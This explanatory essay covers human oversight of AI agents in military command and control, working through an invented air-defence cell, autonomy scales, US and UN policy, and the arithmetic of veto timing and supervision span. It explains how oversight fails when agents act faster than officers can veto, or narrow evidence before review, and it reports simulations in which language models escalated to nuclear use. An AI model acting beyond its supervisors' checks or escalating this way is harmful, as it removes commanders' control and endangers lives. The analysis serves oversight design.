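# Human-machine teaming and the oversight of AI agents in military command and control

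## What commanders supervise when they use AI agents

Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces. It takes up most of the day in a headquarters, where staff track friendly and enemy forces, draw up plans, propose targets, move units, and revise plans when circumstances change. Armed forces are now giving parts of that work to AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools and memory to pursue a goal over many steps, without instructions for each step. Commanders are still responsible for the result, so staff have to supervise the agents, which often work faster than anyone can read.

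### Command, control and intent

Command sets the purpose and the initial conditions, and control adjusts them as events unfold. A general exercises command by giving the airfield priority over the fuel depot, and a captain exercises control by turning a radar when a raid comes from an unexpected direction. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the US Army's research laboratory and one of its battle labs, makes much the same distinction. It defines command as making decisions and ordering action, and control as monitoring and influencing that action through direction, feedback and information. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) adds that such a definition does not specify who or what performs each function. An analyst can therefore describe a machine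 taking over part of control without first settling whether doctrine permits it.

Under mission command, a commander states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves subordinates to choose how to do it. This depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. McDowell and colleagues trace the practice to the nineteenth century, when armies outgrew their means of communication. The Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke responded by developing officers who could predict one another's actions without exchanging messages. An intent can be short because the officers who read it already share years of training. An AI agent has not had that training, even if its model has learned doctrine from text, so anyone who proposes commanding agents as subordinates has to explain what would replace it.

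### Decision support, agents and the loop

Headquarters already use decision-support systems, which analyse data and give people assessments, predictions or recommended actions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University defines the AI versions more broadly, as systems that "ingest, generate, share, and act upon information". The words "act upon" extend the definition to systems that do more than advise.

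A decision-support system can also be an agent, because "decision support" describes what people use a system for and "agent" describes how it works. Richard and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and look for four traits: the system runs without direct human intervention, responds to changes nobody anticipated, takes the initiative in pursuing an objective that an operator has set without giving a procedure, and communicates with people and other systems, sometimes handing tasks to further copies of itself. A program that ranks targets by a fixed formula supports decisions but has almost none of these traits. By contrast, a system asked to keep the picture current might work out which radar to query, query it, find a gap and pass part of the job to a second agent. That system is an agent even if it only ever shows the operator a recommendation.

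Richard and colleagues separate three levels that people tend to confuse. The model does the interpreting and reasoning. The agent is the model plus its memory, its tools and the control loop that sequences its steps. The deployed system is an assembly of agents and operators in an organisation. A commander supervises the deployed system, and good results for the model alone are fairly weak evidence of how well that system performs. Human-machine teaming, in which people and automated systems divide a task and depend on each other's work, also happens at this level.

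Military writing describes the human's role by its position relative to "the loop". A human in the loop must approve an action before the system can take it, while a human on the loop can stop the system but does not have to approve what it does. The difference matters when an officer fails to respond because of overload, distraction or a broken link. With a human in the loop, the system then waits and opportunities are missed, whereas with a human on the loop, it goes ahead with actions that no one has examined.

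### One decision cycle in an air-defence cell

The worked examples from here on use an invented air-defence cell that guards an airfield, and its figures are invented too. The cell's agent fuses radar tracks, moves sensors and proposes which interceptor to assign to each incoming aircraft. At peak, the agent produces 60 recommendations an hour, including revisions, for two approving officers. If they split the queue evenly, each officer receives one every two minutes on average. The cell's rules let the agent move sensors without approval, though an officer can reverse the move. An officer must approve before any interceptor flies.

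The usual way to describe what such a cell does is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force officer John Boyd devised. Its central claim is that the side that cycles faster gains an advantage. One pass through the invented cell runs as follows:

1. Observe. Several radars report detections. The agent works out which detections belong to the same aircraft and joins them into a single track. Where a track is uncertain, the agent turns a radar towards it.
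2. Orient. The agent estimates what each track is, where it is heading and how urgent it is. The officers look at the resulting display and set it against what they know from elsewhere, such as a friendly flight due back about now.
3. Decide. The agent proposes an interceptor for a track. An officer approves the proposal, rejects it or changes it.
4. Act. The interceptor launches, and the radars report what happened, which starts the next pass.

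Before an officer is asked to approve the use of an interceptor, the agent has already decided which detections count as one aircraft and where the radars should look, without anyone's approval. Suppose the agent turns a radar north to resolve a doubtful track and leaves the south thinly covered. If the display then shows no tracks to the south, the officer cannot tell from it whether the sky there is empty or no radar is looking. The officer is therefore in the loop for the decision to use the interceptor, but at best on the loop for the air picture that justifies it.

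This is hard to see in Boyd's model, which shows a single decision-maker going round a loop. NATO's more detailed version, the C2-Cycle, divides the sequence into collecting, decision-making and effecting around a connecting function. Richard and colleagues object that both versions leave out who holds authority for what, how levels of command interact and how information flows between them. They prefer Alberts and Hayes's 2006 scheme, which describes any command arrangement by who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. An AI agent changes all three, often without any explicit decision by the organisation. On this view, choosing which source to query, as with the radar in the invented cell, is a decision right because it determines what information the commander will reason from.

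### Two difficulties for the supervisor

An AI agent may finish acting before a person understands the situation. Armed forces want these systems for their speed. CSET quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US Central Command during the 2026 campaign against Iran, as saying that AI tools cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. In the same statement, he promised that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Both can be true, but the tools have not shortened the time a person needs to understand what they are deciding.

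McDowell and colleagues suggest that some of the slowness was useful. Staff procedures are full of repetition, restatement and group discussion. They propose that these habits evolved so that commanders and staffs under stress would understand the situation and trust one another well enough to keep working toward the same goal. People who introduce new technology often aim to replace these same habits. The paper is a vision of future command and reports no experiment, so its account of how the procedures arose is a hypothesis. It is plausible, though, because an officer who spent hours helping to build a plan knows things about it that an officer who has just received it does not.

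Oversight depends on the intervention window, the time between the first sign that a system is going wrong and the moment its effect can no longer be prevented. Richard and colleagues argue that agents shorten this window, especially when they delegate to one another, because an error can then pass through several agents and into the operational picture before anyone sees it. Requiring approval helps less than one might expect, because events continue while the agent waits. In the invented cell, the agent will wait indefinitely for the officer, but the aircraft keeps approaching. Slower processes leave more time to intervene. US forces plan their daily air sorties on a 72-hour timeline, so if an error occurs on the first day, somebody may catch it in the next two. CSET sees AI as an opportunity to revisit that timeline too.

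The other difficulty is that the agent may not behave in the field as it did under test. Testers observe a sample of what a system can do and infer the rest, which works only if the system in the field resembles the one they tested. Richard and colleagues find several reasons an agent's behaviour may differ. Each of its steps feeds the next, so small variations accumulate, and two runs from the same starting picture can end quite differently. An agent may gain access to data sources, tools or subordinate agents that it did not have during testing. An agent that keeps a memory also drifts as it is used, even if nobody updates its software.

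Richard and colleagues drew on 240 testing practices described in 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and on about a dozen interviews. They ran no tests of their own, and they state that they inferred the strain on established methods mainly from the properties of agents. Classified programmes may have solved problems that the public record leaves open. The paper does not measure how often fielded agents go wrong, but its argument about inference from test results does not depend on that frequency. If the system in service differs from the one that was tested, the old results do not support a conclusion about it until someone shows that they still apply.

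An AI agent that works fast and also changes is harder to supervise than one that does only one of these. Officers can check each output of a slow agent, even if it changes, and they can rely on thorough prior testing of a fast agent that never changes. With an agent that is both fast and changing, they have to depend on test results that become less reliable as the agent changes.

### What is in use at the end of 2026

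The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for command and control. It began in 2017 as a project to apply machine learning to drone footage, and the software company Palantir later built it into a platform. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026), Maven draws on more than 150 data sources by Palantir's account, marks possible targets and no-strike zones on a display, and recommends a weapon and munition for each target. Palantir says that people select and approve the targets. According to CSET, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at over 100,000 in September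 2026, compared with about 50,000 in January. Tom's Hardware had reported just over 20,000 active users in the spring, so either that number was old or the two counts measure different things. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

Maven is thus widely used, although the figures come from officials with a programme to promote. This is evidence about decision support, and it does not show that those headquarters use agents in the stricter sense, which plan their own steps and delegate to one another. Tom's Hardware reports that NATO acquired a version of the same American system in March 2025, but the purchase does not show how much NATO's officers depend on it or what they allow it to do.

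The US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) introduced AI agents in the strict sense when it launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's digital and AI office leads the project with the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, supply the technology. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* (2026) reports that the first uses will be military decision-making and predictive targeting. The department wants units to share one network instead of each building its own tools.

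According to the announcement, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". This bars the agents from making the final decision in the decision cycle or acting on it, but leaves them to observe, orient and draft options. If agents reduce forty possible targets to three and a commander picks one, the commander has selected the target, but only after the agents discarded thirty-seven others. In January 2026 the Department of War had described the project more broadly, as covering everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The two statements are consistent if agents assist along the whole chain while people keep control of the selection and the strike. However, the exclusion appears in a press release, which describes the system but does not bind its users.

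It is unclear whether anyone uses Agent Network. The department named partner commands and contractors, but it did not identify any unit that had received the agents or give user numbers or test results. Most of its claims were in the future tense, and the rigorous testing it promised had yet to happen. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites a single unnamed intelligence security official with no direct part in the programme. The official said that many defence offices were starting to deploy agents and that there was enthusiasm for letting people build their own, but called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and governing all of them nearly impossible. If the official is right, some agents are in use in the department, but the public evidence on Agent Network itself shows little more than that it was launched.

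The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command is even further off. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a single four-star headquarters to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had put forward a similar idea in June, in its version of the annual defence bill. The command would deal mostly with unmanned vehicles, which act at the end of the cycle, while Maven and Agent Network serve the earlier stages. A memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for a first working capability. A new combatant command needs authorisation in law, and by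 December support in Congress looked doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The memo's signatories wrote that if no legislation comes, the secretary can delegate his existing authorities. That might give the project's staff some of the powers they want, but it would not create the command.

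## Deciding which decisions an agent may take

An agent can have a great deal of autonomy in one part of its work and almost none in another, so "How much autonomy should the agent have?" is a poor question to start with. The agent in the invented air-defence cell moves radars without asking, but it cannot launch an interceptor without an officer. Engineers worked out how to divide such questions into smaller ones long before AI agents existed.

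### Ten levels and four functions

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank worked at MIT on underwater vehicles that people operate from a distance. Links to such vehicles are slow, so the operator has to leave some choices to a computer. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) they set out ten levels for how much to leave. In the short form that later writers adopted, the scale runs:

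1. The person decides and acts with no help from the computer.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then has to inform the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
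9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its program determines that it should.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

A human in the loop works at level 5 or below. "On the loop" is less precise and can cover two levels that a commander should keep apart. At level 6 the person can stop an action before it happens, while at level 7 they learn of it afterwards and may only be able to reverse it or prevent the next one.

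A single level of automation for a whole system still leaves out a good deal. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, therefore assigns a separate level to each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. They advised designers to judge a proposed level first by its effect on people's workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

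Here is their method applied to the invented cell.

| Function | What the agent does | Level | What an officer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Chooses which radar to query and where to point it | 7 on paper, 8 in practice | Reverse a move after noticing it |
| Analysing information | Joins detections into tracks and estimates what each one is | 7 | Question a track, seeing mainly the finished result |
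| Selecting a decision | Proposes one interceptor for a track | 4 | Approve, reject or change the proposal |
| Carrying it out | Sends the launch order after approval | 5 | Withhold approval |

The first row has two numbers because the display does not show which sectors the radars have left uncovered, so an officer has to ask. A reviewer who read only the written rules would record a 7.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, offers a newer scale with five levels. Each level requires people to maintain a certain kind of engagement, from checking outputs at the lowest level to doctrinal limits and validation before deployment at the highest. The scale goes back to assigning each system a single level. This makes the scale easier to write into policy, but it describes the cell less well, because the agent is roughly at the second level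 when it proposes interceptors and at the third when it moves radars.

### Choosing the sources is part of the decision

The agent scores lowest in the table on selecting a decision and sending the launch order, so the cell looks cautious where it matters. But how much caution those low scores reflect depends on the levels in the upper rows.

Suppose an aircraft approaches and does not answer the identification signal. The agent queries a second radar and a passive sensor, which both confirm that something fast is close, and it proposes sending an interceptor. It could also have consulted the airfield's list of expected flights, which would have shown a friendly transport due back with a broken transponder. An officer who approves the proposal has made a reasonable choice on the evidence in front of them. The agent made the bad decision, at level 7 or 8, when it stopped looking without checking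 the list.

Without the agent, a human track operator would hold that decision right, and could choose whom to call and explain the choice to the commander. Annett and Giordano write that handing such choices to a machine generally narrows the options before human review begins. They say early intelligence and surveillance deployments have already demonstrated this, but their essay gives no figures.

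The commander can regain some of this right without approving every query. Standing orders can name the sources that the agent must consult before it proposes an interceptor, and each proposal can list the sources the agent skipped. Every compulsory query takes time, so the list of required sources has to be short. The commander should choose these sources, and the choice matters more than it seems to.

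### Five tests for each function

Levels describe how work is divided, but not whether the division is a good one. To judge that, a commander can ask five questions about each function. Can someone undo the action? How bad is the worst plausible error? How much time is there? Can a person check the output with the information and skill they have? Does the law require human judgement at this point? The answers for the invented cell might look like this.

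| Function | Can someone undo it? | Worst plausible error | Time available | Can an officer check it? | Does law call for human judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The radar can turn back, but a missed aircraft stays missed | A raid arrives unseen | Seconds | Only if the display shows coverage | Not directly |
| Analysing information | Yes, until someone acts on the track | A friendly aircraft appears as hostile | Seconds to minutes | In part, against the flight list and raw detections | In part, since the attacker must know what the target is |
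| Selecting a decision | Yes, until launch | The cell attacks the wrong aircraft | Usually minutes | Yes, if the evidence and alternatives are visible | Yes |
| Carrying it out | Rarely | A friendly crew dies | Seconds | Only that the order matches the approval | Someone must still be able to cancel |

Adding these answers into a score would be a mistake because they can conflict. Short time is a reason to delegate, but severe, irreversible harm is a reason not to. When both apply, requiring an officer's approval may give the commander little more than a signature, because the officer cannot examine anything in the seconds available. The remaining choices are to decide earlier, by fixing the area, period and type of target within which the agent may act, or to keep the agent out of the task. Annett and Giordano similarly observe that at high levels of autonomy, human authority moves into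 design and policy, and deliberation at the moment of action is lost.

Some actions are reversible only for a limited time. Moving a radar, for example, is reversible only until something flies through the gap in coverage. It would therefore be safer to ask how long an action stays reversible and whether anyone is likely to notice a mistake within that time.

Of the tests for delegating a decision, commanders can do the most about whether a person is able to check the agent's output. An officer can check a proposed interceptor by comparing it with the others on the runway. Confirming that six detections belong to one aircraft is much harder without the raw data and some training in reading it. If the cell cannot supply both, it should record the analysis as delegated to the agent, even if the approval procedure implies that a person checked it.

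Ceder reports in *Military Times* that US Army Cyber Command, which operates, defends and attacks networks, already has a governance board that decides task by task whether an agent may work unsupervised. Staff first watch agents perform routine tasks. The command gives every agent the same work role as a human and trains it for that role, and each team of agents checks in with the human team daily. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that all work still had a human in the loop.

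Releasing agents one task at a time is a good approach, because the board can consider the severity of each task separately, and clearing an agent for one task does not clear it for the next. However, Eubank did not set out the board's criteria, and his own example shows how awkward its job is. He said an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Checking that work would take about two and a half weeks even if it needed only a tenth of the original effort, so there will be strong pressure to release the task or to check only samples of it. A release also rests on the behaviour that staff observed, and an agent that keeps a memory may change afterwards, so it would make sense for each release to expire.

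### What US policy requires

Commanders apply their own tests within rules that others set. The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. According to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". When the department revised it, Breaking Defense (2023) quoted Michael Horowitz, the official responsible, as saying that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

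The directive sets stricter requirements for weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. These weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected do not need this approval, and the invented cell belongs in this group as long as an officer really does choose the targets. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they protect staffed installations from attacks too fast or too numerous to handle by hand, provided they target equipment and not people. The system might therefore still not need senior review if the cell's commander moved launches from level 5 to level 6 during a mass raid.

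On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which gave the department 90 days, until about 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the updated version every year. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* suggests that the update could radically change the American approach. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so the 2023 wording remains the safer guide to the policy.

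Military doctrine has moved ahead of the directive. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. A new chapter describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and expects future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, that is a move from level 5 or below to level 6 or 7. The chapter also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas. Asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This does not strictly conflict with the chapter's account of future systems, because the official was describing present practice.

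Congress may write some of this into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes text for the 2027 defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Liang notes has lacked a clear definition, and specifies some of what it requires. Systems would have to allow supervision and termination, include fail-safes for manual control, supply enough monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that they work against adaptive adversaries, although the administration has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

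None of this is law yet. The House version is less detailed and defers more to the Pentagon. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed it in July, shortly after a Senate vote to open debate had failed. The chambers had still not agreed on a text in mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

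Suppliers have also tried to set limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against it. Under the June memorandum, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies. This pressure on suppliers leaves more of the limit-setting to the directive and to Congress.

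### What the UN talks settled

The international talks on autonomous weapons have run for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that, before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument without settling whether it would be binding. The group's 2025 drafts used the standard of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Like the American phrase, it leaves open how much judgement a given context needs.

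The conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) says that the experts are to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus among 128 parties, so a single objection can block a treaty.

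Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, regretted a missed opportunity. The conference changed no obligations for commanders in 2026. The law of armed conflict still applies to autonomous weapons, and no treaty sets a minimum level of human control over them.

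### Why rules for weapons can miss decision support

The test in both the directive and the UN talks is whether a machine can select and engage a target by itself. A decision-support system that leaves final approval to a person passes this test, however much it has shaped the choice. The Department of War's assurance that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" closely follows the test's wording.

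*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two kinds of system for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. It divides targeting into four phases: setting objectives, developing target lists, executing the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase, while decision-support systems can operate across several phases. The decision to use force may begin in any of the first three phases, so a rule that covers only execution may apply after that decision is already under way.

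An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can go on to attack it directly, whereas if a decision-support system makes the same error, somebody has to act on it before anyone is hurt. That extra step offers protection if the person can detect the error, but the tests above suggest that they often cannot.

One remedy is to widen the definition. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the decision to kill is increasingly made in the software that fuses sensor data and assigns targets, while officials still picture a drone. It proposes that the directive cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. Its formal definition, however, keeps the old condition that the agent selects and engages "without further intervention by a human operator". Under that wording, the directive would not cover Maven or the invented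 cell once an officer clicked to approve. Without the condition, it might cover software that schedules fuel deliveries. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues more mildly that the definitions need an update, and sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap.

Blanchard and Bruun give diplomats three options: add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or give it no special treatment. They consider all three defensible and say the choice depends on political will. After November, the first looks difficult because it would add a broader subject to talks whose members could not agree to use the word "negotiate". Regulating functions seems more promising than broadening the definition of "weapon". The Senate committee's requirement to record target-selection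 data and logic would be a step in that direction, provided the final law applies it to systems in which a person gives the last approval.

### Nuclear decisions and escalation

The use of nuclear weapons is the one decision that governments have come close to reserving for humans. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of and involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both are political statements that a later government could drop. The Senate committee's text would add a legal ban on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

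The 2022 statement is broader because it includes "informing". An AI system that assesses whether missiles are incoming informs a decision without initiating anything, and the Senate text appears not to restrict it. Liang notes that the committee also left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. The gap between weapons and decision support therefore also exists in nuclear command, where an error would do the most harm.

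Experiments with language models give some reason to care about the advisory role. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play national leaders against each other in simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action that did not have to match it. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the 21 games, but full strategic attacks were rare. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced their level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

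An earlier experiment used more players and older models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight simulated nations, all run by the same model, choose from 27 possible actions each day for two weeks. They tested five models in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five escalated to some degree, in patterns that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The version of GPT-4 without safety training was the most erratic.

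These numbers need cautious interpretation because a game that offers nuclear options at increasing levels of escalation, with no population to answer to, may encourage their use, and neither study had humans play the same game for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Models and experts agreed on much, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario shifted their choices considerably. None of the three studies tested a fielded military agent, but they show that a commander cannot assume a general-purpose model will be cautious by default. Payne's deadline result is worrying because headquarters want agents most when time is short.

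Decisions to escalate fail nearly all five tests. They are hard to reverse, the harm from a mistake has no upper limit, and nobody can check a forecast of an enemy's reaction until the enemy reacts. An agent may still be useful for listing options in a crisis, but people should choose among them and decide whether to drop any of the mild ones.

### Should the law fix a minimum of human involvement?

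Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and defensive systems that must react at once would be exempt. The group accepts that autonomy is useful and that air-defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis have had it for decades. Those systems follow fixed rules that engineers can trace, whereas machine-learning models infer their rules from data and can be wrong without any sign of it when inputs differ from that data. Speed, volume and lost communications make autonomy attractive, but supervisors also check least under these conditions. The group adds that a requirement for human involvement becomes much harder to impose once a service has bought a system and built its habits around it.

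Opponents can answer that an enemy will not wait for a person to decide. If jamming cuts the link to a drone, nobody can approve its actions, and a drone that needs approval is useless. The advocacy group calls this the strongest operational case for removing people from the immediate loop. It replies that nobody can recall a weapon that is out of contact, so the risk of an unintended attack is then at its highest. The waiver is meant for such cases, though it could leave the rule with little effect if commanders issued it routinely.

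A broader objection is CSIS's argument that indefinite caution is not neutral, because Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, CSIS says that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the platforms themselves and that Russia has come closest, which suggests a smaller lead. CSIS also wants American forces to gain their experience in training and exercises, which a rule about lethal engagements would hardly interfere with.

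The most serious objection to the proposal is that five seconds is too short. An officer in the invented cell has an average of two minutes per recommendation, 24 times the proposed minimum, and may still be unable to check the track behind it. A legal minimum could let a service claim that an officer had exercised judgement when the officer had only waited. The group's better reply is that the rule would make human approval the default, so anyone who wanted full autonomy would have to ask for it and give reasons. That default would be worth having even if an officer can do little in five seconds.

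Even so, the exemption for urgent defence would probably cover the hypothetical cell whenever a raid was under way. Where the rule did apply, it would protect only the last step, and the agent could still decide which targets reached the officer. The group's second proposal would require suppliers to document a system's training data, known failures and appropriate uses before the Pentagon awards a contract, when a commander's staff could still decide which functions to withhold from the system.

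## Calculating the time and staff that supervision needs

A veto is useful only if an officer can exercise it before the agent's action takes effect. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. A commander can use simple arithmetic to work out beforehand when that warning applies to a particular headquarters.

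### Whether a veto can arrive in time

Suppose the commander of the invented air-defence cell lets the agent launch interceptors during a mass raid unless an officer objects. The agent then mistakes a returning transport for an attacker. An officer takes 20 seconds to notice the wrong label, 40 seconds to understand what is happening and 30 seconds to decide, and the order to stop takes 5 seconds to reach the launcher.

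20 + 40 + 30 + 5 = 95 seconds

In this invented case, the intervention window opens when the wrong label appears and lasts 60 seconds. The order arrives 35 seconds after the window closes, so the officer cannot prevent this launch, even though the cell's procedures put the officer on the loop.

Even if an alarm cut the time to notice to zero, the other steps would still take 75 seconds. The officer would have to save another 15 seconds on understanding and deciding, the steps the officer is there to perform.

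The sum also needs some margin. If 95 seconds is an average, a 95-second window would be too short in a large share of cases. Planners would do better to time the whole sequence in exercises, with officers who are busy with other work, and plan on a duration that nearly all of them can meet.

If the veto fails, the commander has three alternatives. The agent can wait for approval before each launch. The commander can set limits in advance on where and against what the agent may launch. Or the cell can slow the system down, for example by holding every launch for 40 seconds after the agent announces it. That would lengthen the window to 100 seconds, but an attacker flying at 250 metres per second would get 10 kilometres closer during the hold. Air-defence staff can judge whether losing 10 kilometres puts the airfield at too much risk more easily than they can judge whether officers are "sufficiently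 involved".

### How many agents one person can supervise

The span of supervision is the number of agents one person can oversee without neglecting any. The usual formula comes from research on robots and uses two measurements. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to restore its performance.

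Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, which is interaction time divided by the sum of interaction time and neglect time. The number of robots is one divided by that share:

span = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

An agent that can run unattended for 8 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention takes up a fifth of the supervisor's time, so the span is 5. The supervisor attends to all five agents in 10 minutes and returns to the first just as it needs help again. The "plus one" is the agent that currently has the supervisor's attention. If agents stop work while the supervisor attends to them, only four of the five are working at any moment.

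*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses the same idea of tolerance to neglect to work out how an operator could spend the time that a robot leaves free, on other tasks or on more robots.

A span of 5 requires the agents to need help strictly in turn and leaves the supervisor no time for anything else. In practice two agents may need help at once, or the supervisor may not notice that one does. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add waiting time to the interaction time:

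span = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With a 2-minute wait, this gives 8 ÷ (2 + 2) + 1 = 3 agents.

A waiting agent takes up none of the supervisor's time, so the extension does not follow from the time budget. On time alone, each agent would need 2 minutes in every 12, so one person could serve six agents, each of which would wait for 2 of those 12 minutes. Cummings and Mitchell count the wait as interaction because the vehicle should have been getting attention then. Three agents is a sensible planning figure if a waiting agent can do harm, but probably too low if it merely pauses. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as an upper limit, not a prediction. The wait also depends on the number of agents, so a cell that goes from five agents to three should measure it again.

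Both versions assume that the vehicles are alike and work independently, which is doubtful for AI agents that hand tasks to one another. Richard and colleagues expect opacity, adaptation and delegation to increase the load on supervisors. They did not assess how well people can supervise such systems, partly because that requires studies with human operators. Applying the formula to AI agents in a headquarters therefore means extrapolating from robots.

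### Experiments with several vehicles

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots that searched a maze. Groups of eight people raced for cash prizes. Each had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured how many were active on average. The average was 1.46 with simple robots that stopped at the first obstacle and 5.11 with robots that could plan a route around nearby obstacles. The second average rose to 9.09 in a maze with fewer obstacles.

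Tripling the speed of the simple robots, without changing their intelligence or controls, cut the number of active robots from 2.54 to 0.89. Each robot reached its next obstacle sooner, so people could not keep even one going all the time. A figure for how many agents an officer can supervise therefore means little unless it is given with the agents' speed and the difficulty of the situation.

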